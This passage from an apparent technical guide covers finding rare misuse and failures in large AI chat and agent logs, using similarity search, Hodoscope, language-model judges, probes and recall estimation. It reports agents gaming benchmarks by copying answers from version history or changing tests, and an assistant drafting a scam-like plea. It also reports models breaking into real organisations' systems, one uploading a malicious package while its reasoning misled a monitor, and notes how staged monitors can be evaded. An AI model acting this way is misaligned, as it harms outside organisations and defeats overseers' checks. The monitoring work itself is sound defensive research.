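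The greedy rule produced a poor classifier at this scale. Coleman and colleagues suspect that its labels went to near-duplicates, which are much more common among 10 billion images. A company with billions of log records should expect the same problem, since users paste popular prompts and agents repeat the same commands.

These results all come from images, but the team also used SEALS to look for plot spoilers in Goodreads book reviews. That task is closer to a log search, because spoilers can give away anything and a sentence's topic isn't enough to identify one.

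### Why scattered concepts did worse

Coleman and colleagues studied when SEALS works by linking every record to its nearest neighbours, then checking which positives for each concept were connected through links between positives alone. For most ImageNet concepts, the largest connected group contained the majority of the positives. Any two positives in that group were only a few links apart, so a search that found one could quickly reach the others.

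OpenImages concepts were more fragmented. SEALS trained much better classifiers for "monster truck" and "blackberry" than for "electric blue" and "meal", because monster trucks look alike, while an electric blue car and an electric blue dress share little besides their colour. Raising k from 100 to 1,000 added links between fragments and increased the mean average precision on OpenImages from 0.386 to 0.395, close to the 0.399 of a full scan.

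SEALS can also cross a patch of innocent records, because it looks up the neighbours of negatives too. But it must label those records first, and the greedy rule avoids records that look innocent. A scam concept such as "someone asks for money under a false identity" is probably more like "meal" than "monster truck", because the wording and story vary so much.

A theorem in the paper describes the same difficulty. Assume that a flat boundary separates cases from non-cases in d dimensions, that records within a distance δ of each other count as neighbours, and that γ is the greatest distance from any starting record to those with the opposite label. If the starting records are diverse enough, the number of labels needed to locate the boundary to within an error ε grows no faster than

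d(γ/δ + log(dδ/ε))

The γ/δ term describes a slow phase in which the search moves towards the boundary in steps no longer than δ. In the fast phase that follows, the error shrinks exponentially with further labels, matching the best known rate for active learning with no restriction on the pool. Most labels go into the slow phase when the starting records lie far from the boundary and neighbourhoods are small.

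The theorem helps explain SEALS but guarantees nothing for the example log. It assumes at least d − 1 labelled starting records, where d is the length of each vector, so vectors of 1,024 numbers would need 1,023 records. It also assumes a flat boundary between scams and everything else, which may not exist.

### LASER and labels from language models

LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), a recent OpenAI method of this kind, combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluations. The name suggests a loop in which a classifier on embeddings selects records, a reasoning model examines them, and the results train the classifier for the next selection.

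This division of labour makes sense because the logistic regression is much cheaper to run than the language model. It can score a stored vector of 1,024 numbers with about a thousand multiplications. Excluding any reasoning tokens, a short verdict on one conversation costs about two cents at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, so 20,000 verdicts would cost about $400. A person taking a minute over each would need 333 hours. With labels this cheap, the search can explore unfamiliar groups and take smaller steps.

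The classifiers can be quite ordinary. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes eight logistic regressions, one for each risk factor for psychological harm, that work on 3,072-dimensional embeddings of chatbot replies. It also describes a neural network that predicts all eight factors together. So that the network also learns to predict rare factors, positive examples get extra weight in training, in proportion to the square root of how rare they are. In the first round of the scam search, where five labels in 100 are cases, this would make each seed count about 4.5 times as much as a negative.

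If a language model does the labelling and mislabels courier notices as scams, the classifier will learn to select courier notices, and the next batch will contain more of them. The language model will then mislabel those too, so precision will appear to rise while the search drifts away from real cases. People should therefore label part of every batch.

### Cases that no seed resembles

Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 scams in the example log are demands for rental deposits, written in Portuguese, and that they resemble none of the five seeds or their neighbours. A search in rounds could confirm hundreds of parcel and romance scams without ever showing reviewers a rental scam. Relabelling, retraining and raising k may not help, because the classifier gives all the rental scams low scores. Investigators need to find a rental scam by another method and add it as a new seed.

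One possible source is a random sample read by a judge. A sample of 100,000 conversations costs about $2,000 at the same list price, but has only a 14% chance of containing at least one of the 150 deposit scams. A million conversations would cost $20,000 and raise the chance to 78%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the one or two scams in that larger sample would also have to be picked out from about 1,000 false alarms.

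Checking other records from the same account can be an easier way to find different kinds of cases. A scammer who demanded payment for a parcel may also have asked someone for a rental deposit, and the shared account links the two messages even though their vectors are far apart. This doesn't work when each scammer uses only one story or opens a new account for each story.

#### Worsening user sentiment

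Users' reactions can also help find failures. In Sheahan's study, ChatGPT conversations where the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The judges did not need a list of failures to look for, and they sometimes found problems that the user had apparently not noticed.

Doubling the rate is a modest gain when cases are rare. If the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and those conversations are twice as likely to contain a failure, they hold only about 10% of all failures. Searching them is therefore much better for supplying new seeds than for finding every case. Once a judge has identified an unfamiliar failure, a similarity search can look for others like it, including in conversations where the user stayed cheerful.

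One of Sheahan's examples is close to the scam search. A user asked for help rewriting increasingly intense pleas for money, including a request for a gift card. The assistant first warned against asking for money but then wrote a polished message. The judges flagged the conversation because the user's drafts mentioned distress, and Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch. Most scammers who get what they want have no reason to sound upset, so a company should not rely on users' mood to detect misuse.

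The method also depends on a capable judge. On a test set that combined real conversations with others written to provoke failures, GPT-5 identified misalignment better than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than o1. GPT-5's severity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 7, were also closer to those of human experts.

#### Comparing groups with Hodoscope

Another approach is to compare two groups of records and look for behaviour that is common in only one of them. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) does this with AI agent logs. Users can compare, for example, a new model's logs with an old one's without describing the misbehaviour, as long as they have a reason to think one group might have more of it.

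Hodoscope first has a language model summarise each action in two lines, one saying what the agent did and the other why. The summaries leave out file names and other details of the task, so that similar conduct in different programs gets similar vectors. The tool embeds the summaries, places them on a two-dimensional map and estimates how densely each group fills each part of it. At any point on the map, the difference for a group is

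Δ = density of this group − average density of the other groups

The map shows areas with a positive difference in red, and a reviewer can click on any action to read it.

For reviewers who prefer a list, the tool scores each action by multiplying a weight based on Δ by the distance to the nearest action already chosen. An action with the full weight of 1 at a distance of 0.2 scores 0.2, so it comes before one with a weight of 0.1 at a distance of 1.5, which scores 0.15. The reviewer therefore gets varied actions, mostly from places where the groups differ.

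The tool uncovered a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must recreate code that has been removed from a software library. The original code was still in the project's version history, and agents had been copying it. After the maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

Zhong and colleagues also looked for two kinds of cheating that were already known. In ImpossibleBench, agents get coding tasks that they can only pass by cheating, for example by changing the tests. In the SWE-bench logs of iQuest-Coder-V1, the model used 79 of its 4,006 actions to look through the version history, where it could find the answers. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, to reach the first clear example of misbehaviour.

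| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Variety alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope required reviewing 6 to 23 times fewer actions than random review did. Choosing actions only for variety was worse than random on average in all three tests. Greedy k-centres had failed on images in much the same way. Summaries made the most difference for iQuest, where raw actions apparently clustered by task and tool. Replacing the summarising and embedding models with older, weaker ones barely changed the results, so a company could probably run the method cheaply.

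A judge alone may not supply these first examples. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 one of the actions that looked up the answer in the version history, it classified the action as a routine step. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

Adding examples to a judge's instructions can make it miss more cases. Six examples from Hodoscope raised the share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught at a 5% false-alarm rate from 36% to 44%, but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's share from 86% to 58%, perhaps by focusing it on those particular tricks. Using the examples as seeds avoids this problem because the judge's instructions stay the same.

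The scams in the example log are far rarer than the target behaviour in these tests, which made up 1.1% of the actions in ImpossibleBench and 2.0% of those in iQuest. Even if 100 of the deposit scams came from new accounts with a million conversations between them, they would make up only 0.01% of those conversations. Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehaviour in very few records may not form a visible cluster, and that behaviour equally common in all groups won't stand out either. Investigators would need a much narrower group, such as the accounts named in a bank's fraud reports. They would also have to discard harmless differences between groups, since people in one country may write more about renting.

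#### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company can also look for seeds before a failure appears in its logs. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how OpenAI's researchers took real conversations with an earlier model and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They could then search the new replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour. The researchers say this would have revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking before the model was released. An example found this way could serve as a seed on the first day of deployment.

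Outside researchers can do something similar with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. A judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of problem. In a sample of this size, one example corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, but a failure must occur at a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

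In another test, on 10,000 WildChat prompts, they prompted the judge to describe anything misaligned, without giving it a list of problems. These descriptions could be used as seeds to search for failures that nobody had thought to track, though 10,000 prompts are too few to catch very rare ones.

Old chats are a weaker source of seeds for finding agent failures. When Sheahan and Carroll used the WildChat results to predict how often each problem occurred in real ChatGPT use, their errors were about 37 times larger for the six problems most closely tied to agents than for the rest. Most of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user turns, so they are unlikely to contain failures that develop over hours of tool use.

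## Checking candidates with language models and people

A search can return far more candidates than people have time to read, so a company can check them in stages. A filter that needs little compute discards most records, a language model judges the rest against a written policy, and a person decides on the records the model flags. The similarity search can serve as the filter by discarding records that score below a cutoff.

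The company finds a case only if it passes every stage. Suppose the filter passes 80% of cases, the judge flags 90% of the cases that reach it, and people confirm 95% of those. The share that survives is

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.684

Of the 1,000 scams in the example log, the filter misses 200, the judge misses another 80 and the human reviewers miss 36 more, which leaves 684. If the filter caught 90% of the scams instead of 80%, the process would find about 86 more, while perfect human reviewers would add only 36.

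The same rates also give an estimate of how many scams the checks wrongly rejected. If investigators confirm 600 scams that passed a judge and reviewers with these rates, the search had put forward about 700 scams, and the checks rejected about 100 of them. Finding more scams may then take less work by rereading rejected candidates than by running another round of searching.

Sampling the traffic is also a stage. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of Anthropic's monitors read 25% of the high-impact tool calls from common internal coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. If the monitor samples calls independently at the higher rate, it has a 25% chance of reading a harmful act that takes one call and a 94% chance of reading at least part of one that takes ten. A second stage removed false alarms and left about 50 agent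 runs a week for researchers to read.

### What a filter saves

If a filter passes a share s of the records to the judge, the average cost per record is

cost of the filter + s × cost of the judge

The table uses the half-price batch rates that Anthropic lists for its current models. As before, each conversation has 2,000 tokens and each verdict 100. The filter passes 1% of the log, or a million conversations.

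| Judge | Reading the whole log | Reading what the filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $250,000 | $2,500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $12,500 | $125 |

If Fable 5.2 writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, its costs triple to $3 million and $30,000. Sending a 2,000-token policy with every conversation would add $800,000 for the whole log, but caching the policy so that the model doesn't reprocess it each time reduces that addition to about $20,000.

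A similarity cutoff on stored vectors costs almost nothing, but it misses scams that don't resemble the seeds. The company could instead have Haiku 5.5 read everything and pass 1% to Fable 5.2, for a total of $22,500. This filter doesn't depend on resemblance to a seed, so it seems worth the extra money for an important search.

### Activation probes

An activation probe is another filter that takes little compute, because it reuses the activations that the deployed model computed for each token during the conversation. The probe is a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression.

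Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Averaging the activations over the whole prompt worked worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. A short dangerous passage gets lost in a long prompt, much as one bad turn disappears from a pooled embedding. A better version scores each token separately and keeps a moving average:

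aₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 aₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and the prompt's final score is the highest value of a. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.01, but the moving average peaks at 0.999.

This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. Using it as a first stage before the team's most compute-intensive classifier cut total compute by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing performance.

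*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two-stage systems that stop Claude from giving dangerous answers. In one, a small model checked all traffic and passed about 10% to a model that used three times as much compute. The small model still accounted for 77% of the total compute. Another system used a probe as its first stage, and the team ran this system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system used about a fortieth as much compute as the team's earlier single classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, which would be 50,000 conversations in the example log.

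Probes are harder to use for searching old records. They add almost no computation only while the model is running, so the company must have trained the probe before the conversation took place. It can store one score per record for each kind of misuse it already knows about, but those scores won't help find a new kind.

A filter also saves money more reliably than it removes false alarms. Suppose the judge would wrongly flag 10,000 conversations if it read the whole log. Many of them would be payment reminders and fundraising appeals, which resemble the seeds and so would pass a similarity filter. If all 10,000 pass, the share of innocent conversations that the judge wrongly flags rises from 0.01% when it reads the whole log to 1% when it reads only what the filter passes.

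Two-stage checking works better when the stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that some pairs of classifiers slightly outperformed the stronger classifier alone, probably for this reason. However, they warn that if an attacker learns to fool the weak first stage, the strong second stage never checks the attacker's inputs.

### Giving the judge a policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes open models that read a written policy together with each conversation, then give a verdict and their reasoning. Investigators can edit the policy and rerun the model without retraining it. A conventional classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from examples that labellers marked according to it.

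OpenAI uses a similar internal model, and first runs small, fast classifiers to select content for the model to process. LASER, the OpenAI method described earlier, also pairs classifiers that need little compute with reasoning models. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A company with five seeds, or even 600 confirmed scams, has too few examples to train such a classifier.

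Even the example's short definition, messages pressing someone for money under a false identity, leaves some cases undecided. A novelist may want a scammer's letter for a chapter, or a debt collector may sign with a work alias. The assistant may refuse to write a message but supply a "sample" for a course on fraud. The policy should say how to classify each of these cases and require the judge to quote the sentences its verdict depends on. It should also allow the answer "unclear", so the judge can send difficult conversations to a person instead of guessing.

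Investigators should test any examples they add to the policy, since the Hodoscope team found that examples made one judge miss more cheating.

A failure can also go unreported because the judge has no category for it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judge scored its conversations for intent, brand voice and personalisation. In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, of which the judge had caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the judge flagged nothing.

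The judge had recorded many of these problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the contents of the cart or the step where the customer confirms the order, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice. The notes had no effect, because the final check failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. A log search should therefore let the judge describe problems in its own words, and people should read some of those descriptions, including ones from conversations it passed.

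The company also needs to know how often its judge is wrong, which it can't learn from the seeds. A judge that recognises all five seeds could still miss up to 45% of other cases, at 95% confidence and assuming the seeds are typical. METR, which evaluates AI models, describes the same problem in *MALT* (2025). It had been using language models to look for cheating by agents but had no reliable labels for checking them, so it built a set of manually reviewed agent transcripts that includes harmless runs as well as bad ones.

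### When false alarms outnumber cases

Suppose a judge reads the whole example log, flags 90% of the scams and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other conversations. It returns 900 scams and 10,000 innocent conversations, so its precision is about 8%. Reading them all at one minute each would take a person 182 hours. If reviewers wrongly confirm even 1% of the innocent ones, the company will treat about 100 innocent conversations as scams.

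A company that wants only the number of scams might hope to skip this reading and correct the judge's count with a formula. Let p be the share of records that the judge flags, r the share of cases it catches, f its false-alarm rate and θ the true prevalence. The flagged records are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating r and f from a calibration set, a set of records that both people and the judge have labelled.

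In the example, p is 0.000109. With the correct values of r and f, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.00001, or 1,000 scams. The table shows how the estimate changes when the company has the false-alarm rate slightly wrong.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated number of scams |
|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 2,111 |
| 0.00010 (correct) | 1,000 |
| 0.00011 | −111 |

An error of 0.00001 shifts the estimate by about 1,100 scams, which is more than the whole class. A much larger error in r shifts it less. If the judge catches 90% of scams but the company thinks it catches 80%, the company will estimate 1,125 scams.

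Measuring f precisely enough would take a very large calibration set. If people labelled a million innocent conversations, they would expect to find about 100 false alarms, give or take 10, so the standard error of f would still be 0.00001. Labelling that many would take almost 17,000 hours, so it is far quicker to read the 10,900 flagged conversations and remove the false alarms. The company would still need a sample of the unflagged conversations to estimate how many scams the judge missed.

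*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, which means the judge barely distinguishes cases from other records. Here r − f is 0.9, close to the maximum of 1, and the correction still fails because p and f are nearly equal. A company could therefore be unable to count its cases this way even with a judge that is excellent by the usual measure.

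A negative estimate is at least an obvious warning. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, sets the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share is below the false-alarm rate. In its calibration set, GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. A set of that size can be adequate when matches are common, but it is too small to establish a rate of one in 10,000.

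That study also assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the data, which is probably untrue of a chat log. Suppose all the judge's false alarms come from a million conversations about parcels and payments, 1% of which it wrongly flags. If there are 10% more such conversations before Christmas, f rises from 0.00010 to 0.00011. A company that kept using the old value would overstate the number of scams by more than 1,000.

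*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles these errors when it uses a language model to label a daily sample of what users saw. The team shows that false alarms cause most of the error when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views are violations and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the views the model flags are not violations. The team therefore writes prompts that keep false alarms as low as possible while still catching enough violations. It estimates the error rates on records drawn by the same sampling method as the main data.

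Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate, f, reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example log, a judge that catches 90% of scams would stay below that threshold only if it wrongly flagged fewer than one conversation in a million.

The correction also can't recover the true rate when a check flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If the check catches no cases and raises no false alarms, the formula divides zero by zero.

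### Wink and common failures

These errors matter much less when the behaviour is common. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, built a system at Meta that detects when a coding agent goes wrong and sends it advice. They read hundreds of runs that users had disliked and sorted the problems into categories. They then had language models look for problems in each category, and required at least 80% of the flags to be correct. Claude Sonnet 4, given examples from users' complaints, did best.

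The team applied these classifiers to a random sample of about 43,000 runs from five weeks of use. The classifiers flagged at least one problem in 29% of the runs.

| Problem | Share of runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeatedly failed to use a tool correctly | 14.0% |
| Made changes nobody had asked for | 6.6% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% |

If 29% of runs really are bad and a classifier catches 90% of them, it can wrongly flag 9% of the good runs and still have a precision of 80%. For the scams in the example log, the same precision requires a false-alarm rate of about two in a million, roughly 40,000 times lower. The 0.00001 error in the false-alarm rate that ruined the scam count would change Wink's count by less than one run.

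False alarms also do less harm in Wink, because the agent only receives unnecessary advice. A company that bans users for fraud needs much higher precision, so it should have people check the judge's decisions before it acts on them.

### When reviewers disagree

When cases are rare, a simple agreement rate is a poor measure of whether human reviewers identify the same ones. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 conversations and each flags ten, with only five in common. They agree on 99% of the conversations, yet each rejects half of what the other flagged. The company should measure agreement on the flagged conversations separately.

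Pinterest validates its model against the majority vote of three human reviewers. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. Voting helps much less when the policy is unclear, because all three reviewers may misread it in the same way.

Investigators should ask reviewers why they disagreed. If someone overlooked a sentence, a second reading resolves the disagreement. If both understood the conversation but interpreted the policy differently, investigators should clarify the policy and rerun the judge on everything it has already classified, including the candidates it rejected. They should also recheck the seeds, since some may no longer qualify under the clarified policy.

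Some conversations will remain borderline. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's false alarms are rarely harmless content and that policy specialists usually judge them borderline. Pinterest still counts them as errors, then uses them to improve the prompt. If 60 of the 600 scams in the example were borderline, the company could report them separately from the 540 clear cases, so that a later policy change wouldn't look like a change in users' behaviour.

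Human reviewers can also reject cases that the judge flagged correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that looked for flaws in training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. The same mistake seems likely in the scam search, where reviewers of the judge's output would reject eleven of every twelve conversations and might get used to doing so.

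A second reader can check both acceptances and rejections. In one batch, Zhang and colleagues had a second reviewer try to refute each of 147 suspected problems, and 85 held up. If a search aims to find more cases, the second reader should also try to overturn a sample of the rejections. But every additional reader sees private conversations, so the company has a reason to limit second readings to difficult candidates.

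### Anthropic's incident scans

In 2026, Anthropic searched for extremely rare failures, and its first scan missed one because the scan left out some relevant records. The search began after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed.

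Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first scan, which started on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs. In each incident, Claude was trying to find a hidden piece of text in a hacking exercise and broke into a real organisation's systems. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

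Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records to save time. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate, the company found another set of runs with internet access that this search had missed. Anthropic scanned them and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Even a perfect judge would have missed this incident in the first scan, because the search hadn't found the transcript.

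The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many from other evaluations, training environments and subagents (agents that work for other agents). The transcripts came mostly from evaluations and training rather than users' chats, so the scan doesn't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

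This scan first flagged transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, 1.9% of the total. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts.

The first stage looked for online addresses, because a model that attacks a real system online will usually have to use the system's address. A transcript therefore didn't have to resemble a known incident to be found. Investigators could do the same in the scam search by passing the judge every conversation that mentions a payment, a gift card or a bank account. The judge would receive many innocent conversations, but also rental scams that look nothing like the seeds.

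The second scan found the four incidents again, which is reassuring but a weak test, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The judge could still have missed an unfamiliar incident, and Anthropic's later tests give reason to take that possibility seriously.

In those tests, Anthropic ran one of its regular monitors, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a filter, on the first three incidents. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because this reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

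Removing the reasoning would have made the monitor miss another of the incidents. An internal research model had broken into an unrelated company's system and then written in its reasoning that it had caused real harm. The monitor flagged this only because of that statement, and flagged nothing when given the actions alone. A company that searches agent logs should therefore run its judge both with and without the agent's reasoning, and have people review what either run flags. This roughly doubles the compute needed for judging, but if a filter has already removed 98% of the records, the second run still takes far less compute than judging the whole log once.

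## Estimating recall from random samples

If a search has found C cases and missed M, its recall is

recall = C / (C + M)

Investigators know C, but they don't know M because nobody has read the missed cases. Suppose the search in the example returned 20,000 conversations, and reviewers read them all and confirmed 600 cases. The remainder is the other 99,980,000 conversations, which contain the 400 cases that the search missed. Any cases that reviewers wrongly rejected would also count as missed, but we assume for now that there are none.

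Labelling the candidates more carefully can't reveal M, the number of cases in the remainder. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two collections that have the same candidates and labels, but whose remainders contain either no cases or nothing but cases. Someone who reads only the candidates can't distinguish the two collections, so no upper limit on M smaller than the whole remainder can be valid for both. To establish a smaller limit, investigators have to read some of the remainder.

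The share of the remainder that are cases is the elusion rate. If the remainder holds N₀ records and the elusion rate is e, then M is e × N₀ and

recall = C / (C + e × N₀)

In the example, the elusion rate is about 4 in a million. A rate of 1 in 10,000, which may also sound low, would mean about 10,000 missed cases and a recall below 6%. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen warn against treating a low elusion rate as a sign of high recall in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (2020), because the number of missed cases also depends on how many records are left unread.

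### What a clean sample can show

An elusion test reads a random sample of the remainder and counts the cases in it. Call the sample clean if it contains none. If the elusion rate is e, the chance that n random records are clean is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a certain complication can be 95% confident only that its rate is below 1%.

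Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) explain in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that the rule approximates the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. Clopper–Pearson limits use exact binomial probabilities, so they remain valid for very small counts, where the usual estimate plus or minus two standard errors is unreliable. According to a statistics note from the University of York, a two-sided 95% interval uses a tail probability of 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n, so a company should state which kind of limit it reports.

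The table applies the rule of three to the example log. The last column gives the chance of drawing a sample with no cases when the remainder contains 400.

| Size of clean sample | Upper limit on elusion rate | Missed cases still possible | Recall shown to exceed about | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.06% | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.6% | 99% |
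| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 6% | 89% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 | 38% | 30% |
| 500,000 | 0.0006% | 600 | 50% | 13% |

At one minute per conversation, a reviewer would need 50 hours to read the sample of 3,000. The sample would almost certainly be clean, but the company would learn almost nothing about recall, because the chance of a clean sample would differ by no more than one percentage point whether the search had missed 400 cases or none.

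To show that recall exceeds 50%, investigators need about 500,000 random draws with no cases among them, which take more than 8,000 hours to read. If the remainder holds 400 cases, a sample of that size contains two on average and has none only 13% of the time. When a sample does contain cases, the upper limit is the elusion rate at which a sample would contain that few or fewer only 5% of the time. To calculate it, investigators replace the 3 in the rule of three with 4.7 for one case, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. After finding two cases, they could show only that recall exceeds 32%, even though it is 60%.

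A larger sample can contain a few cases and still show that recall exceeds 50%. For an 80% chance of showing this, the company would need to label about 8 million conversations, of which about 32 would be cases. This is close to the 9.6 million labels that Marchant and Rubinstein's formula gave.

A language model could do most of this reading. At the batch rate for Claude Fable 5.2, 8 million short verdicts cost about $80,000. If the model wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000, people would have to read about 800 false alarms along with the real cases. They can remove the false alarms, but they won't see the cases the model misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the limit on missed cases stays valid if investigators divide it by the lowest share of cases the model could be catching. If the model catches at least 90%, a clean sample of 500,000 shows a recall of 47% instead of 50%.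 That 90% is hard to establish, particularly for cases unlike any the company has seen.

### How few labels could be enough

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no cleverer audit can avoid most of this work. Suppose an audit has to rule out m or more missed cases. Let δ be its chance of wrongly passing a search that missed that many, and β its chance of failing a search that missed none. When nothing has been missed, the audit must still read, on average, at least

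(1 − β − δ) × N₀ / m

records from the remainder. This holds even if it labels every candidate and chooses each record in light of the labels so far.

In the proof, m cases are placed at random in a remainder that had none. An audit of T records misses all of them with probability at least 1 − mT/N₀. When that happens, the records read are identical to those from a remainder without cases, so the audit gives the same verdict. If T is too small, the audit will pass too many bad searches.

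For 600 missed cases, with δ at 5% and β at 50%, the minimum is about 75,000 labels. The simple clean sample requires 500,000, but a perfect search always passes it. A better method could need fewer than 500,000, but 3,000 would still be too few. The minimum applies to the worst case, in which the missed cases could be anywhere. If they tend to have high similarity scores, sampling high-scoring records more heavily can reduce the number of labels needed.

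The bound depends on the number of remainder records per missed case, so a clean sample of 300 can give a useful bound for one search but not for another. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 100,000 sentences, of which a filter selects 30,000. If a sample of 300 from the other 70,000 contains no relevant sentences, the filter missed at most 853. In a second sample, of 500 selected sentences, 100 are relevant, so the filter found at least 4,983. Together, these limits put recall at 85% or higher, with 95% confidence. In the example log, a clean sample of 300 shows only that recall is at least 0.06%.

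The limit is also sensitive to a single discovery. In their example, finding one relevant sentence among the 300 would raise the limit from 853 to 1,287, and finding two would raise it to 1,668.

### Elusion tests in law and medicine

Lawyers and medical researchers worked out most of these methods. In a lawsuit, a company may have to hand over every document on some subject from a collection of hundreds of thousands. A systematic review combines all the studies on a medical question, and researchers have to find those studies among thousands of search results. Both groups use technology-assisted review, which works like active search but needs a rule for when reviewers can safely stop reading.

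In legal work, an elusion test samples the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal-search specialists, reports that these tests are supplementing or even replacing the older method of measuring recall on a random sample of the whole collection. Sampling only the unread part saves the most labels when that part is small. If a search selects 80% of a collection, an elusion test needs about a fifth as many labels to set the same limit on missed documents. The search in the example leaves 99.98% of the log unread, so the saving is negligible.

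Reviewers can also bias the test. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that they may judge documents differently if they know the documents all come from the discard pile. Someone who expects to find nothing may overlook a borderline scam, and one missed case can change the result. Investigators can mix confirmed cases into the sample without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

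### Testing until a sample passes

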